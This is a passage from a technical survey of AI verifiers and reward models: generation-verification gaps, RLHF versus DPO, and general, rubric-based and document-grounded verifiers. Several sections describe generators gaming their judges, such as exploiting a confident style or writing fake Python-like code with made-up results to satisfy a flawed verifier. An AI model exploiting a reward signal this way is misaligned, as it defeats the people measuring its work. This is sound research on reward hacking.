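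Later work partly disputes the result on factual questions. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the gap was missing because the models had seen the facts often enough to judge and produce answers about equally well. This can't be the whole explanation, since the largest Qwen-2 model still got most of the questions wrong. The source of the wrong answers may matter more. Davidson and colleagues created them by altering correct answers, whereas Song and colleagues used the model's own mistakes.

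*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the same measure on three models with 1 to 2 billion weights. The models took turns answering mathematics problems, each seeing the earlier answers, and trained without access to the correct answers. Their average accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the benchmark, and their average gap shrank by 26–40%. One would expect this if training teaches a model to write answers that it could previously only recognise.

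### Proofs and programs

*Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models check each step of their own solutions to difficult open-ended mathematics problems, with human annotators deciding which steps were right. All three models judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. A model that accepted every step would score the same on judging as on writing, so a higher judging score is evidence that the model can tell right steps from wrong ones when most steps are right. It is weaker evidence when most steps are wrong, because a model could then get a higher score by rejecting every step.

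Judging programs can be harder than writing them. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025) gave models programs that had failed on Codeforces, a programming contest site, and asked for an input that would expose the error. The models often couldn't find one, even when they were given a correct solution to the same problem. With the solution supplied, the difficulty lay in finding the flaw. This test is stricter than asking whether a program is correct, because a model is much less likely to succeed by guessing.

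*Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) trained judges to pick the one fully correct program from lists of two to five without running any of them. Random choice succeeds 32% of the time. One judge trained to answer without lengthy reasoning succeeded 39% of the time on new problems, even though every wrong program failed at least half of its tests. The paper also includes a harder set in which the wrong programs pass 70–90% of their tests, making them closer to the mistakes a good generator would make.

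Judges can become much less reliable as generators improve. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that one judge without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% from a strong one. It also rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. Because a single accuracy figure hides such differences, *Variation in Verification* (2025) separately measures how often judges recognise correct solutions and how often they recognise wrong ones, while varying problem difficulty and the strength of both the generator and the judge.

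Learning to judge sometimes improves production. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) compared models trained only to answer problems with models trained only to judge their own answers. The two groups answered with similar accuracy. But when Razin and colleagues trained a model to judge Hamiltonian cycles, it still couldn't produce any. One possible reason is that better judgement helps a model catch its mistakes as it writes, but only if it can already solve some of the problems.

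### Knowing that an answer is bad and explaining why

A judge may detect that an answer is poor without being able to say what is wrong with it. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained OpenAI models to summarise one aspect of a text, to judge whether a summary had flaws, and to write critiques. They compared the three abilities by drawing two summaries from the model and choosing between them in different ways:

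- **Generator:** choose at random.
- **Discriminator:** choose the summary that the model considers less likely to have flaws.
- **Critique:** have the model criticise both summaries, and choose the one whose critique people consider less serious.

The quality of the chosen summary shows how useful each ability is. Like training, this method compares outputs for the same prompt, so predicting which prompts are hard doesn't improve a judge's score.

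Choosing outputs by the model's verdicts or critiques beat choosing at random, except on tasks the models couldn't do at all. Verdicts worked better than critiques for summaries and 3-SAT logic puzzles, while critiques worked better for addition and reading comprehension. The discriminator-critique gap on summaries stayed about the same as the models became more capable. Saunders and colleagues took this as a sign that even large models may detect flaws that their critiques leave out. They also suggested that a model might instead recognise the style of a person who tends to write poor summaries and mark the summary down without detecting any flaw.

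People working alone found flaws in 54% of the model's summaries, but those who could see the model's critiques found flaws in 78%. If people miss flaws that a model can point out, measurements of the model that treat unaided human verdicts as correct will be inaccurate.

Training can also improve critiques without improving verdicts, as it later did for Shao and colleagues' proof verifier.

### How accurate a judge has to be

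When right answers are rare, even an accurate judge can be a poor filter. Suppose that 1% of a generator's outputs are right, and that a judge is correct 95% of the time on right and wrong outputs alike. Out of 10,000 outputs:

| | Written | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 100 | 95 |
| Wrong | 9,900 | 495 |

Of the 590 accepted outputs, 95 are right, or about 16%. For 90% of accepted outputs to be right, the judge would have to reject about 99.9% of all wrong outputs.

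Judging everything twice and keeping only what passes both times would raise the share from 16% to 78%, but only if the errors in the two rounds were independent. Using several different judges may not make the errors independent either. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine frontier models used as judges were worth only about two independent votes.

Reinforcement learning can still improve the generator with this judge if the judge's errors are random, meaning that they depend only on whether an output is right. Right outputs then score 0.95 on average and wrong ones 0.05. The average over all outputs is 0.059, so the average advantage is about +0.89 for a right output and −0.01 for a wrong one. Most of the rewarded outputs in any one round are wrong, but if the generator repeats a wrong output, the judge will reject it 19 times out of 20. Over many rounds, these rejections outweigh the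 mistaken rewards.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turn this into an equation for GRPO. Let $J$ be the chance that the judge accepts a right output minus the chance that it accepts a wrong one, which is 0.9 here. If $p$ is the share of wrong outputs, $\sigma(p)$ the standard deviation of the scores and $\eta$ the learning rate, then

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

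The share of wrong outputs falls whenever $J$ is positive and rises whenever it is negative. Random errors slow learning but don't change its final result. In this example, learning is initially about 2.6 times slower than with a perfect judge, mainly because the errors spread out the scores more and GRPO divides by that spread.

Experiments only partly support this. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% on MATH-500, compared with 76% with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed only 30%, although $J$ was still 0.4.

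The argument breaks down when errors are systematic and the generator can learn to trigger them. Suppose the judge still accepts 5% of the wrong outputs, but they are always the ones written in a certain confident style. Its error rates before training are exactly the same as before. The optimal-generator formula with $\beta = 0.1$ gives very different results in the two cases:

| Output | Before training | After, random errors | After, systematic errors |
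|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1% | 99% | 11% |
| Wrong, confident style | 5% | under 0.1% | 89% |
| Wrong, other styles | 94% | 1% | 0.1% |

Outputs in the confident style always score 1, while correct outputs average 0.95, so training reinforces the style. By the end of training, the judge accepts nearly every wrong output the generator writes, and $J$ has fallen from 0.9 to slightly below zero. Measuring the judge's accuracy before training would not have revealed the problem.

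In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) found the same contrast when they trained models on arithmetic problems. Moderate random errors by the verifier only delayed learning. But when the verifier also accepted any answer containing the word "python", the generator learned to write Python-like code with made-up results, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. Wrongly rejecting correct answers in a particular format did much less harm, because the generator learned to avoid that format.

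A systematic error does this kind of damage only if the generator finds and exploits it. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models from three families using real software tests that wrongly accepted some programs but were better than chance. The share of wrongly accepted programs in the output did not grow in any of the three families.

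## Why learning a judge first can beat learning directly from the data

Suppose developers have 90,000 pairs of summaries and know which summary people preferred in each pair. They can train the generator directly to make the preferred summaries more likely. Or they can fit a reward model to the pairs and then train the generator to earn high scores from it, as in RLHF. The second method needs an extra model and many sampled outputs, but it usually produces a better generator. Swamy and colleagues set out to explain why.

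The result is puzzling because everything the reward model learns about people's preferences comes from those same pairs. A theorem called the data processing inequality says that processing data cannot add information to it. If $Z$ is computed from $Y$ alone, then $Z$ reveals no more about $X$ than $Y$ does:

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Someone who knows a trial only from its transcript can't learn more about it by summarising the transcript, and may lose information. In RLHF, $X$ is what people prefer, $Y$ is the set of comparisons and $Z$ is the reward model. Sampling new summaries adds no information about what people prefer, because the reward model scores them and no person sees them.

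The advantage of learning a judge first is puzzling only when the judge learns from the same fixed data as the generator. A proof checker, or a verifier that looks up a cited paper, supplies information that the training data lacked, so we should expect training against one to help.

### Direct preference optimisation

The best-known direct method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. It uses the implicit reward described earlier, $\beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$. This omits a constant for each prompt, which cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one score from another. In the three-answer example with an accurate verifier and $\beta = 0.5$, training raised the right answer's probability from 0.30 to 0.76 and lowered the plainly wrong answer's from 0.60 to 0.21. Their implicit rewards are 0.46 and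 −0.54, which differ by 1, as do the verifier's original scores for the two answers.

DPO puts the implicit reward into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the generator to maximise

$$\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

where $y^+$ is the preferred output and $y^-$ the rejected one. This is the same logistic regression that fits an ordinary reward model, except that the scores come from the generator's own probabilities. DPO needs no separate reward model, and in its original form it is offline, which means that the generator never writes anything during training. It still inherits weaknesses of learned rewards. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025)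 lists corrupted preference labels, overoptimisation and a bias towards long answers as problems for both DPO and standard RLHF.

### When both routes lead to the same generator

Swamy and colleagues proved that the two routes give the same result under ideal conditions. The simplest version of the theorem replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for randomness (entropy) and sets $\beta = 1$. It assumes that both routes find the exact optimum and that reward models and generators can express the same functions, meaning that every available reward function is the log-probability $\log \pi(y \mid x)$ of some available generator, and vice versa.

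The proof has two steps. First, both routes fit the same formula to the same comparisons, choosing from the same set of functions. They must therefore find the same function, so the fitted reward model is $\hat r(x,y) = \log \hat\pi(y \mid x)$, where $\hat\pi$ is the generator that the direct route finds. Second, the optimal generator for a reward $r$ is proportional to $e^{\,r}$, and

$$e^{\,\hat r(x,y)} = e^{\log \hat\pi(y \mid x)} = \hat\pi(y \mid x)$$

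Reinforcement learning therefore finds the same generator as the direct route. If there are several optima, both routes have the same set. This holds for any number of comparisons, whichever outputs they cover. A second theorem extends the result to DPO with a reference model, under the further assumption that the available generators include the best possible ones.

### The summarisation experiments

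The researchers then tested whether the two routes produced equally good generators. They used Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion weights and about 93,000 human comparisons of short summaries of forum posts. Each model first learned to summarise by imitation. They then trained one copy of each with offline DPO, and added a single layer to another copy and trained it as a reward model on the same comparisons.

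The reinforcement learning route used online DPO. The generator wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. The loss and settings were the same as for offline DPO, so only the pairs differed. GPT-4o then compared the trained models' summaries of 600 other posts with human-written ones. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the model's summary, averaged over three training runs.

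| Training | 1.4B | 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Offline DPO | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Offline DPO, two passes | 52.2 | – |
| Online DPO, starting from the imitation model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Online DPO, starting from the offline DPO model | 59.3 | 59.4 |

Online DPO won by about six points with the same starting model and the same number of updates. With 600 posts, the standard error of a win rate from one run is about two points, so chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large in both models. The smaller model also gained almost ten points when trained with online DPO after offline DPO, with no new human data. A second offline pass added 2.5 points, so extra training explains only part of that gain.

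A generator might win by exploiting GPT-4o's biases rather than by writing better summaries. To check this, the researchers also measured how well the generators met the training objective, which combines fit to the comparisons with closeness to the reference model. Online DPO improved that measure too. But the experiments covered only one task, with summaries of at most 53 tokens and models far smaller than today's. The researchers also sampled from the generator only once, before online training began, whereas most reinforcement learning keeps sampling as the generator changes.

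Several earlier studies cited in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) also found that collecting new preference pairs from the updated model after each round worked much better than offline DPO.

### Other explanations for the gap

One explanation is that feedback on the generator's own outputs is more useful, as Tang and colleagues concluded in 2024. Swamy and colleagues reply that this feedback comes from a reward model trained on the old comparisons. With enough computing power, one could work out the optimal generator from the reward model without sampling. This argument shows that new samples add no information about people's preferences, but they could still help a real optimiser, which takes a limited number of steps.

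An experiment designed to test whether reward models make better use of varied data than generators do also bears on this question. The researchers replaced the human comparisons, which covered summaries from many sources, with pairs written by the imitation model and judged by GPT-4o. Offline DPO then won 56.8% of the time, and further online training raised this to 65.2%, so a large gain remained even with less varied data. But online DPO starting from the imitation model reached only 58.8%. Its lead over offline DPO shrank from 6.4 points to 2.0, which is small enough to be due to chance.

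Swamy and colleagues find this unsurprising, because both methods were now learning from the imitation model's summaries and differed mainly in the source of the labels. But one would also expect this result if much of the original gap came from training on the generator's own outputs.

Venkatkrishna and colleagues found a similar gap when they trained models to pick out correct programs. Online GRPO beat offline DPO by 23 percentage points for models with 1.5 billion weights and by 7 points at 14 billion. The small DPO models did worse than random choice, partly because many of their verdicts were unreadable. This evidence is only indirect because the reward came from known correct answers, so each new sample brought new information.

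Perhaps new samples make optimisation easier even if they add no information, just as filling in more squares makes a Sudoku easier even though the solution is already determined. Swamy and colleagues tested this by nearly tripling the number of posts used for online training, but the win rate rose by only about half a point for each model. This counts against the idea, although the original posts may already have provided all the help such samples can give.

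Offline methods also control the KL penalty less well, because the penalty depends on what the generator writes and these methods don't use that output in training. Song, Swamy and others proved in 2024 that offline methods therefore need comparisons covering a much wider range of outputs. Swamy and colleagues think this contributes to the gap but doubt it is the whole cause, because adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO narrows the gap without closing it.

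The last alternative explanation is that reward models cope better with unfamiliar outputs. The researchers tested three kinds of reward model on human comparisons held back from training. One was an ordinary reward model, one used the generator's log-probabilities, and the third was DPO's version, which also subtracts the reference model's log-probabilities. At 1.4 billion weights, the models gave people's actual choices likelihoods of 0.593, 0.567 and 0.526 respectively, where guessing would give 0.5. They ranked in the same order when used for best-of-N with enough samples. The ordinary reward model was therefore better even on familiar kinds of output, and this still needed explaining.

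### Searching only among simple judges

Swamy and colleagues propose that the reward model has an easier function to learn than the generator does. In a maze, for example, a judge only has to check that a route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a generator has to know which way to turn at every junction. If training needs fewer examples to find simpler functions, as often seems to be the case even in very large networks, the same comparisons can be enough to learn a good judge but not a good generator.

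Reinforcement learning then finds a generator that is optimal for that judge. The two-stage route therefore searches only among generators that are optimal for some simple judge, while DPO has to search among all possible generators. As an idealised example, suppose there are about a thousand simple judges and a trillion possible generators. Ten perfectly informative yes-or-no answers can single out one judge, but singling out one generator takes forty. Each judge has its own optimal generator, so once the judge is known, finding the generator takes computation but no more data.

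This would resolve the puzzle without violating the data processing inequality. The reward model adds no information about people's preferences, but learning it first builds in the assumption that those preferences follow a simple rule. If the assumption is right, learning takes fewer comparisons.

Swamy and colleagues proved that learning a judge and then training the generator against it with reinforcement learning gives the same result as fitting the generator directly, if the direct fit is limited to generators that are optimal for simple judges. Their proof requires that all those generators are available and that reinforcement learning finds the optimum. They know of no practical way to impose this limit other than learning the judge first.

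One might object that DPO also learns a reward model, so it should benefit from the same simplicity. But DPO stores its reward in the probabilities of individual tokens. In the version without a reference model, the optimal probability of a next token $a$ after the text so far, $s$, is

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \;\propto \sum_{y \text{ beginning with } s,\,a} e^{\,r(y)}$$

The sum covers every way of finishing the output. Even if $r$ is a simple rule, the generator must account for all possible endings at every token, so the implicit reward model can be much harder to learn.

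The researchers offer evidence that summaries are easier to judge than to write. They used reward models of different sizes to choose among 25 summaries. When a generator with 6.9 billion weights wrote the summaries, a reward model with 1.4 billion weights chose about as well as one with 6.9 billion. A larger generator, by contrast, wrote better summaries. These results are consistent with the judge being simple, but larger reward models might also have failed to help because there were too few comparisons to make use of their size.

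### Making judging as hard as producing

If this explanation is right, online training should lose its advantage when the judge is no simpler than the generator. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways.

The first experiment simplified the generator's task by asking for two-word summaries. Such short outputs require little planning, so the generator should be almost as easy to learn as the judge. GPT-4o wrote and ranked the training pairs and judged the results on 6,000 posts. Offline DPO won 21.9% of comparisons, and further online training raised this to 23.2%, a gain of 1.3 points compared with almost ten for full-length summaries.

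Second, they made judging harder by replacing human preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a reference summary that the models were not given. A reward model would need the hidden reference to predict this score accurately, and a generator with the reference could simply copy it. Online training changed the score from 0.354 to 0.352, while a second pass of offline DPO raised it to 0.358, so there was still room for improvement.

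The theory predicted both results, but some competing explanations predict them too. Two-word summaries give a generator less room to move away from the outputs in its training pairs, so explanations based on data coverage also predict a smaller gap. And a reward model that can't predict ROUGE-L well will guide online training poorly, whatever causes its errors.

If this explanation is right, the advantage should also disappear with unlimited data, because enough comparisons would determine the best generator directly. In an earlier version of the experiments, the researchers trained on smaller and smaller fractions of the comparisons, and the advantage stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points. They take this to mean that even the full dataset is far too small to eliminate the advantage, so the prediction remains untested. They also expect a larger advantage on longer tasks, such as those given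 to AI agents, but did not test this.

If the theory is right, a universal verifier will help most when outputs are long and the standard for judging them is simple. It will help less when judging requires already knowing the answer, as with many factual questions.

### A challenge to the explanation

Razin and colleagues dispute part of this account. If implicit reward models were less accurate because they also have to learn to generate, they should do especially badly on tasks where generating is much harder than judging. But in the Hamiltonian cycle experiment, they were slightly more accurate than ordinary reward models.

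The researchers blame reliance on exact wording instead. They analysed a single training update and found that the change in an ordinary reward model's scores depended on its internal representation of the whole output, which tends to reflect meaning. In an implicit reward model, the change also depended on the exact tokens, so raising the score of one good answer could lower the score of another that meant the same thing in different words.

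To test this, they trained both kinds to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed. Both were perfect on the original wordings. On paraphrases, the ordinary reward models were still perfect, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time. The gap was smaller on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general chat preferences, where ordinary reward models were 75% accurate on new examples and implicit ones were 65% accurate. But when models trained on chat judged mathematics and code, the implicit ones were more accurate (72% to 62%).

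Razin and colleagues accept that the difference between judging and producing may still help explain why RLHF produces better generators than DPO. They argue that this difference doesn't explain why implicit reward models are less accurate, and that reliance on exact wording may be another reason for DPO's weaker results.

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, show theoretically that RLHF, offline DPO and online DPO can each perform best, depending on which functions the generator and the reward model cannot express. They also construct a case with a sparse true reward in which RLHF needs far fewer samples than DPO. This supports the idea that a judge can be easier to learn, although Razin and colleagues object that the construction relies on nonstandard reward models.

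### Labelled attempts and expert solutions

*Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of using the same amount of data. One learner imitates $n$ correct expert solutions. The other gets $n$ of its own attempts, labelled for correctness and speed, and never sees an expert solution. It trains a verifier on the labels, then trains a generator against the verifier.

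Each output can have up to $H$ tokens. The reward is 0 at each token until the correct answer appears and 1 at each token from then on, so finding the answer sooner earns more. The error is how far a learner's average reward falls below that of the best expert whose behaviour is reasonably close to the starting model's. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the results are

$$\text{error}_{\text{imitation}} \gtrsim \frac{H}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \text{error}_{\text{verifier}} \lesssim \frac{H}{n}$$

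The first bound is a worst-case limit on every method that only imitates, and the second is a guarantee for one simple method that uses a verifier. With a hundred times as much data, the first falls by a factor of ten and the second by a factor of a hundred. If $H$ and $n$ are both 10,000, the first bound is 100 and the second is 1.

The gap depends on two conditions. The starting model's solutions must vary widely in how quickly they reach the answer, which makes an expert's mixture of short and long solutions hard to copy. The starting model must also have a reasonable chance of producing solutions clearly better than its average, so that the verifier has better solutions to pick out. Setlur and colleagues found that about a quarter of a Llama model's correct solutions to competition mathematics problems were far enough above average to count as clearly better.

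Swamy and colleagues cite this work as further support, but its two learners receive different data, so the result doesn't show that a judge learns more from the same comparisons. Setlur and colleagues also don't assume that verifying is easier to learn than generating. In both accounts, however, the guarantee for the verifier method improves when there are fewer possible reward functions to choose between.

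In experiments on the same kind of mathematics problems, Setlur and colleagues used best-of-N with a learned verifier, because reinforcement learning with long outputs took too much computation. This method used training data about six times as efficiently as imitation, and test-time computation eight times as efficiently. But imitation could do better on problems where the starting model's solutions varied little, partly because the learned verifier made mistakes. In a smaller experiment that did use reinforcement learning, the generator nearly matched the expert until the token budget became large. The verifier was less accurate on longer outputs, and the researchers think the generator had begun to exploit its errors.

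## General verifiers built so far and the models trained against them

The verifiers in those experiments each judged one kind of output, such as summaries of forum posts or solutions to competition problems. Researchers have also trained generators against verifiers meant for many subjects or kinds of task. Some of these verifiers compare an answer with a reference answer, some use a rubric or source documents, and a few use only the task and the output.

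### Generative reward models

Many of these verifiers are generative reward models, which keep the language model's original output layer and so can still write text. *Generative Verifiers* (2024) describes two versions. In the simpler version, researchers fine-tune a language model to judge solutions with "Yes" or "No", and the probability of "Yes" is the score. In the other, the model writes its reasoning first, and researchers can sample several assessments and take a majority vote. When a verifier of the second kind chose among Gemini 1.0 Pro's solutions, the share of school mathematics problems solved rose from 73% to 93.4%.

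Training such a model requires labelled judgements. According to *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025), developers usually train a model to write critiques by collecting deliberately wrong outputs and having people or a stronger model correct them. For a model that compares outputs, they usually ask a person or a strong language model which of two is better. The judge can then learn by imitation or by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 whenever its verdict matches the label. The labels give the judging task a checkable answer even when the original task has none. But the judge also learns to reproduce the labellers' consistent mistakes.

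### Judging with a reference answer

In *General-Reasoner*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) built an answer-checker for subjects ranging from physics to finance. They took questions from educational websites and kept only those with a human-written answer. They used Google's Gemini models to select about a million questions with short, checkable answers and, after further filtering, to write eight solutions to each remaining question. They then dropped every question that Gemini got right all eight times or not at all, which left about 230,000. This removed faulty questions, but also sound ones that were too hard for Gemini.

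Gemini's judgements of those solutions became the training data for the verifier, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The verifier reads the question, the reference answer and the generator's final answer, writes some reasoning and outputs true or false. For example, it accepts "4.9 N·m" where the reference is "4.9 J", while a rule-based verifier rejects it. Out of 50,000 answers that Gemini considered correct, the rule-based verifier accepted 22% and the learned one 79%. If Gemini was right, these figures measure how often each verifier rejects correct answers, but not how often it accepts wrong ones.

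The better verifier made surprisingly little difference to the generator. Ma and colleagues trained the same base model, with 4 billion weights, for 120 steps against each verifier:

| Benchmark | Rule-based verifier | Learned verifier |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 58.1 | 60.1 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 37.9 | 39.4 |
| SuperGPQA (285 disciplines) | 30.1 | 30.5 |
| Mathematics (average) | 50.0 | 50.4 |

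This fits Egashira and colleagues' finding that wrongly rejecting answers does much less harm than wrongly accepting them. The gap might have grown with more training, since the rule-based run stopped improving on MMLU-Pro after about 60 steps. The choice of questions seems to have mattered more. Training a 14-billion-weight model on all subjects instead of only mathematics raised its SuperGPQA score from 35.6 to 39.5, and even its mathematics score from 48.6 to 53.9.

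Most of these general benchmarks are multiple-choice, which can overstate what a model can do. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues removed the answer options from mathematics and engineering questions in SuperGPQA (*Reasoning over mathematical objects*, 2026). OpenAI's o3 dropped from 69.1 to 62.9, and the open model Qwen3-235B dropped from 69.3 to 55.6.

Aggarwal and colleagues wrote 248,000 training problems whose answers are equations, matrices and other expressions that can take many equivalent forms. They examined 168 answers on which a rule-based verifier and o3 disagreed, and human labels matched o3's verdict on 94% of them. For training, they used a verifier with 120 billion weights, about 80 times as many as General-Reasoner's. Four models trained on these problems improved by 7 to 18 points on the researchers' own benchmark.

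### Using the generator's own probabilities

*Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) does without a separate verifier because one would take up memory during training and the generator might learn to exploit the verifier's errors. Its method, VeriFree, trains the generator to make the reference answer more probable after its own reasoning.

Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, developed this idea further. The generator writes its reasoning and an answer. A program then replaces the answer with the reference and reads off the probability that the generator gives to each token of it. The reward is the average of these probabilities, minus the same average when the generator has written no reasoning:

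$$\hat r = \max\!\big(0,\; \bar p(\text{reference} \mid \text{question, reasoning}) - \bar p(\text{reference} \mid \text{question})\big)$$

The subtraction keeps the generator from getting a large reward on questions whose answers it could guess anyway. Yu and colleagues average the probabilities instead of multiplying them because a single token can change a product too much. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, raising the first to 0.05 makes the product five times larger but raises the average only from 0.54 to 0.55.

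Training Qwen2.5-7B on 77,000 of General-Reasoner's non-mathematical questions raised its average over seven benchmarks from 40.9 to 53.6. Training with a rule-based verifier gave 52.6, and General-Reasoner's model scored 52.0. The advantage over rules was larger for a Llama model, which scored 42.3, compared with 38.5 when trained with rules.

One weakness of this reward is that it ignores the answer the generator actually gave. An output with sound reasoning and a slip in the last line can earn as much as a correct one. Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, score the answer itself. They sample several solutions $s_1, \dots, s_M$ to a question and give an answer $a$ the reward

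$$\rho(a, a^*) = \frac{\sum_j \pi(a \mid s_j)\,\pi(a^* \mid s_j)}{\sum_j \pi(a \mid s_j)}$$

where $a^*$ is the reference answer. This is the average probability of the reference answer over the sampled solutions, giving more weight to solutions that are likely to end in $a$.

Suppose the question is "Is quantum physics deterministic?" and the reference answer is "No". Half of the generator's solutions are sound and end equally often in "No" or "It is not deterministic", while the unsound half always end in "Yes". Exact matching gives a reward of 1 to "No" and 0 to everything else, including the correct paraphrase. Xiao and colleagues' method shares the reward among answers that come from the same reasoning, so each correct wording gets 0.5 and "Yes" gets 0. The average reward is 0.25 under both methods, and they prove that the two averages are always equal.

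Wrong answers can also earn partial reward. For a counting problem whose answer is 14, the generator's answer of 14 earned 0.75, but its incorrect answer of 13 still earned 0.31, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to 13 being numerically close to 14.

They compared the reward with several alternatives on 50,000 university-level questions outside mathematics, using two sizes of Qwen3 model. The scores are averages over six benchmarks.

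| Reward | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 30.8 | 38.9 |
| VeriFree | 44.9 | 48.4 |
| Exact match | 46.5 | 49.5 |
| Rule-based verifier | 47.6 | 51.7 |
| General-Reasoner's verifier | 47.7 | 51.8 |
| Conditional expectation | 48.7 | 52.3 |
| Conditional expectation and rule, averaged | 49.0 | 52.5 |

The conditional expectation reward added 17.9 points to the smaller model's score, while exact matching, the crudest check, added 15.7. Training with the conditional expectation reward, which needs no verifier, took 67 hours at the setting in the table, compared with 58 hours with General-Reasoner's verifier.

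### Judging with a rubric

None of these methods works for a letter of condolence, which has no reference answer. A rubric does, and *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out how to turn one into a reward. Each criterion $k$ has a weight $w_k$, which is negative for things the output should avoid. A language model decides whether the criterion holds ($g_k = 1$) or not ($g_k = 0$), and the reward is

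$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k > 0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k < 0} |w_k|\,(1 - g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

With the earlier rubric for letters of condolence (2 for a specific memory, 1 for an offer of help, −2 for advice on how to grieve), a letter with a memory but no offer and no advice scores $(2+2)/5 = 0.8$. A letter with all three scores 0.6. A letter that only says "Sorry for your loss" scores 0.4 because it contains no advice. This doesn't distort training, because the formula equals the plain weighted sum of the criteria, divided by the total weight, plus a constant that is the same for every letter written to that prompt.

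In 2025, Gunjal and colleagues trained models in medicine and science using rubrics written for individual questions. *RUBAS* (2026) extends the method to the safety of AI agents. It also cites work that uses checklists for instruction following and expert-written rubrics for long conversations. Rubrics can help even when a reference answer exists. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise faulty steps in mathematical solutions with correct final answers. It also reports that combining answer checking for closed questions with rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone.

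*Autorubric* (2026) describes a small training run with Qwen3-4B-Instruct as the generator. The 402 prompts contain complicated instructions, and experts wrote an average of 7.4 yes-or-no criteria for each, about 3,000 in all. On 81 prompts held back from training, the model's average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and the number of responses that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30. The responses also became a third shorter, so the model did not gain by padding them. But the researchers used the same 81 prompts to choose which version of the model to keep, which somewhat inflates the gain. The score was also based on the same kind of rubric as the reward.

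### Judging against documents

A verifier can also check answers against documents. In *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model for questions from Tencent's search engine. It reads the question, the answer and a set of supporting documents. Documents alone can mislead it. For example, a document that gives 1949 as the publication date of *1984* seems to support the claim that Orwell wrote the novel that year, but the researchers give 1948 as the year of writing.

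Human annotators labelled every sentence of the training answers twice. One annotator recorded whether the documents supported the sentence, and another, who could search the web, recorded whether it was true and briefly explained why. The reward model learned to follow the same steps in the same order, first by imitating the annotations and then by reinforcement learning.

At first, reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct verdicts made the model worse at finding false sentences. Annotators had marked about 87% of the material correct, so the model could get most of the reward by accepting everything. Performance improved only after the researchers added a reward for judging sentences by their support in the documents and a bonus for catching false ones.

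Even the final model was far from reliable, with an F1 score of 0.34 for false sentences. F1 combines the share of flagged sentences that are false with the share of false sentences that the model flags, and a perfect judge scores 1. A model trained only on the true-or-false labels scored 0.32. Still, a generator trained against both the final model and a second model that scored usefulness improved by up to 30% in correctness and 35% in usefulness.

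### Judging with neither reference nor rubric

*RLLM*, by Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues, gives the full account of the Meta experiments that Facebook Research summarises. The researchers had Qwen3-1.7B, a small model already trained heavily on mathematics, write 16 attempts at each of a set of problems whose answers a program cannot easily check. GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, labelled the attempts right or wrong, and the researchers balanced the labels, which left 18,774 examples. They then used reinforcement learning to train a model with 32 billion weights to reason about an attempt and reach the same verdict as GPT-OSS-120B.

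They then trained the generator on 3,000 hard-to-check problems without showing the judge any reference answers. The table compares this judge with others used in the same way. The mathematics score is an average over five competitions, and the training problems included no physics.

| Judge | Mathematics | Physics |
|---|---|---|
| None (generator before training) | 35.2 | 15.6 |
| Skywork reward model, 8B, no written reasoning | 36.0 | 16.9 |
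| AceMath reward model, 7B, no written reasoning | 36.1 | 16.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, not trained to judge | 38.8 | 17.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained to judge | 37.8 | 15.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, not trained to judge | 41.3 | 16.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, not trained to judge | 41.9 | 16.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained to judge | 43.4 | 18.8 |

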